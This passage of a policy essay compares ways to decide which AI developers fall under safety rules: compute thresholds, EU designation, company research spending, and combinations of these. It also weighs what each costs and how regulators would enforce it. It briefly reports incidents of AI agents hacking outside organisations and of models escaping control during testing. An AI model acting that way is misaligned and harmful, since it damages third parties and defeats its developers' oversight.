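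The Annex gives no weights, and under the European Commission's *Recital 111* the decision rests on an overall assessment. That makes bunching difficult because there is no fixed threshold for a developer to stay just below, but it also prevents developers from calculating in advance whether their models will qualify. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation only after six months and with new reasons.

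By early December 2026, there was no sign that the Commission had used this power. It also seems in no hurry to refine the criteria. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that moved the criteria down the Commission's list of priorities. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission an alert that prompts a designation. The European Commission reports that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. That meeting is not known to have led to an alert.

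The Commission's unused power might still influence a developer planning a strong model just below 10²⁵ FLOP, if the developer expects the Commission to notice. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether this has happened. In practice, the EU has so far relied mostly on a single threshold, because the Commission has not used the second measure.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the company rather than the model. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and suggest that lawmakers could count spending on computing instead, or combine spending with a compute threshold.

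Once the law covers a company, it can cover everything the company does with AI. A developer would keep the same duties if it released a distilled "mini" model or ran hundreds of small models as a team, each far below any compute threshold. The company would report on new abilities and dangerous tendencies in all its models, both at regular intervals and before any decision that could greatly increase risk. Nobody would have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. The law could also cover risks that no measure of a model includes, such as a spy stealing an important algorithm or an employee sabotaging safety systems.

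Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI models are more like financial products than medicines, because developers keep changing them and attackers keep finding new weaknesses. A change in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank as well as its products. But a batch of medicine doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators mostly approve medicines one at a time.

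Events in 2026 support part of the case for laws that cover a developer's activities. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Such a law would settle that question because it would cover testing. Drafters of the EU's code of practice also seem to have had companies in mind. According to an analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a Future of Life Institute website, they assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, although hundreds of models may cross the threshold within a few years.

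Gibson found that pollution moved to the same company's other plants, not to competitors in the same state. This indirectly supports rules that cover the whole company, which would close the easiest route for displacement if AI developers behave similarly. But AI models are easier to move than factory goods, so work could also move to other companies.

The most obvious objection is that companies would divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this, for example by treating banks under common control as one. They add that so few companies would qualify that any attempt would be easy to spot. Their reply is convincing for subsidiaries but not for independent companies that trade with each other. When Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text from an OpenAI model, neither company was hiding anything, and each company's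 spending stayed on its own books.

A company could also reclassify its spending. If it spends $1.1 billion on AI research and can book $150 million of that as the cost of serving customers, it falls below the threshold without changing what it does. The distinction between research and serving customers is getting harder to enforce, because developers increasingly train new models on the output of their finished models.

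Others doubt that the size of a company is a good guide to risk. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published shortly before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) judged general thresholds based on a developer's size undesirable for now and preferred compute combined with other measures. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on AI safety, in 2024 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when he thought smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The bill's thresholds used compute and training cost, but his objection applies even more strongly to a spending threshold of $1 billion.

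Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the best ones. They have no very good answer to this beyond making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Raschka calculates that the best open model is only about three months behind the best closed ones, so such a spread may happen soon.

### Combinations against three routes

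The table compares how well each combination of measures would stop a developer from getting a dangerous model past the rule by distilling it, relying on inference, or splitting the work between firms. "Open" means the route still works. The label in brackets shows whether the entry rests on evidence about AI models or only on argument.

| Combination | Distillation | Inference scaling | Splitting work between firms |
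|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute alone, counting only the model's own run | Open (evidence) | Open (evidence) | Open (evidence) |
| Training compute with private synthetic data counted | Partly closed (argument) | Open (evidence) | Mostly open (argument) |
| Compute and revenue, both required (SB 53's heaviest duties) | Open (evidence) | Open (evidence) | Closed for revenue between affiliates, otherwise open (argument) |
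| Compute, or designation by the regulator (EU AI Act) | Closed if the regulator acts (argument) | Closed if the regulator acts (argument) | Partly closed if the regulator acts (argument) |
| Company research spending alone | Closed for large companies, open for small ones (argument) | Closed for large companies, open for small ones (argument) | Closed between affiliates, open between independent firms (argument) |
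| Compute or company spending, followed by tests at full inference budget | Closed for large companies, open for small ones (argument) | Closed for every developer covered, open for the rest (argument) | Closed between affiliates, open between independent firms (argument) |

Distillation experiments, DeepSeek-R1 and phi-4 show that these routes are open, but they are not evidence that developers take them to avoid the law.

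Every "closed" entry is based on argument, because no government has enforced such a combination long enough to see how developers respond. The strongest arguments are about affiliates, since regulators in banking and other fields have decades of practice looking through company structures. The weakest are about designation, which depends on an agency noticing a model, judging it correctly and being willing to defend the decision.

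### The price of more measures

Extra measures cost small developers the most relative to their budgets, because much of the cost doesn't depend on size. Suppose documenting compute, running tests and paying lawyers costs $500,000 a year. That is 3% of a $15 million training budget and 0.05% of a $1 billion one. Under an "either" rule, even a company with no duties has to check that it is below every threshold. Caputo (2025) credits compute rules with keeping burdens on the big companies that can best bear them, although he expects the rules to work less well as pre-training matters less. A high spending threshold has the same advantage, but tests and designation don't unless something else first limits which companies they apply to.

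Multiple measures also make the law less certain. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that companies already find the Act's distinctions between models, modifications and levels of risk hard to interpret. A developer planning a training run can estimate its FLOP but can't know how the model will score on a benchmark or how many businesses will sign up.

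Flexible criteria give regulators more discretion, which they can use badly. In an August framework, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) says that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of the most advanced models "based on unspecified criteria". The EU's list of criteria is public, and a provider can challenge a designation in court. But the seven criteria have no weights, so a regulator could still base a decision more on trade politics than on risk, or avoid designating anyone because any choice would be controversial.

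Regulators also need enough staff to apply the measures. The EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 people when its enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to Stan. If 200 models eventually crossed the threshold, each person would be responsible for five or six. If the duties applied to 15 companies instead, there would be two or three people per company.

The AI Office has strong powers on paper. It can demand documents, get access to models, order changes and, in serious cases, ask a provider to withdraw a model (law firm Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and turns to its formal powers if those fail. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described an open letter from several civil society groups urging the EU to build the capacity to check what companies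 declare, including their compute and test results. Without that capacity, each new measure adds another self-reported figure that a developer can shade in its own favour.

### One threshold, updated often

Given these drawbacks, a regulator might do better to keep one compute threshold and update it regularly. A single threshold is easy to check and plan around. In the EU, the Commission can already update the threshold without a new law, though Parliament and the Council get at least three months to object.

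Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the goal. To keep covering models with the abilities that 10²⁵ FLOP produced in late 2023, it would now have to be about 6 × 10²³, if algorithms have kept improving at the estimated rate. To keep covering only the most advanced models, it would have to rise with the compute that developers use. At the four- to fivefold yearly growth in pre-training compute that Epoch AI reported in 2025, it would now be around 10²⁷, about twice the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. The two thresholds differ more than a thousandfold. The EU's definition of systemic risk implies raising the threshold, but a government worried about weapons would want to lower it.

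Updating a compute threshold also corrects only for changes that affect all models alike. Distillation and inference scaling make models with the same training compute differ in capability, and no single threshold can correct for that. A threshold low enough to reliably cover models like o1 would also cover much weaker ones like GPT-4o, which probably took nearly as much compute to train.

In practice, threshold updates can be as rare as designations. As of 27 July 2026, the AI Act's text still had the original figure of 10²⁵, more than two and a half years after negotiators agreed on it. Governments lobby for changes that suit their own companies, and developers who have planned a training run want the threshold to stay the same. Comparing an ideal updated threshold with a badly staffed combination of measures would be unfair, because the same small office would probably run either one.

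For a regulator with few staff, the last combination in the table looks like the best compromise. It adds only research spending to the compute threshold that regulators already use, and it requires tests only from developers that cross either threshold. The regulator would still have to update the compute threshold, but mistakes would matter less because a company that spends heavily would be covered anyway.

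That combination would still miss a small company that distils a strong model, spends far less than $1 billion and publishes the resulting model for anyone to download. Designation could reach the company, but only after somebody noticed how capable the model was, and by then copies could be on thousands of computers.
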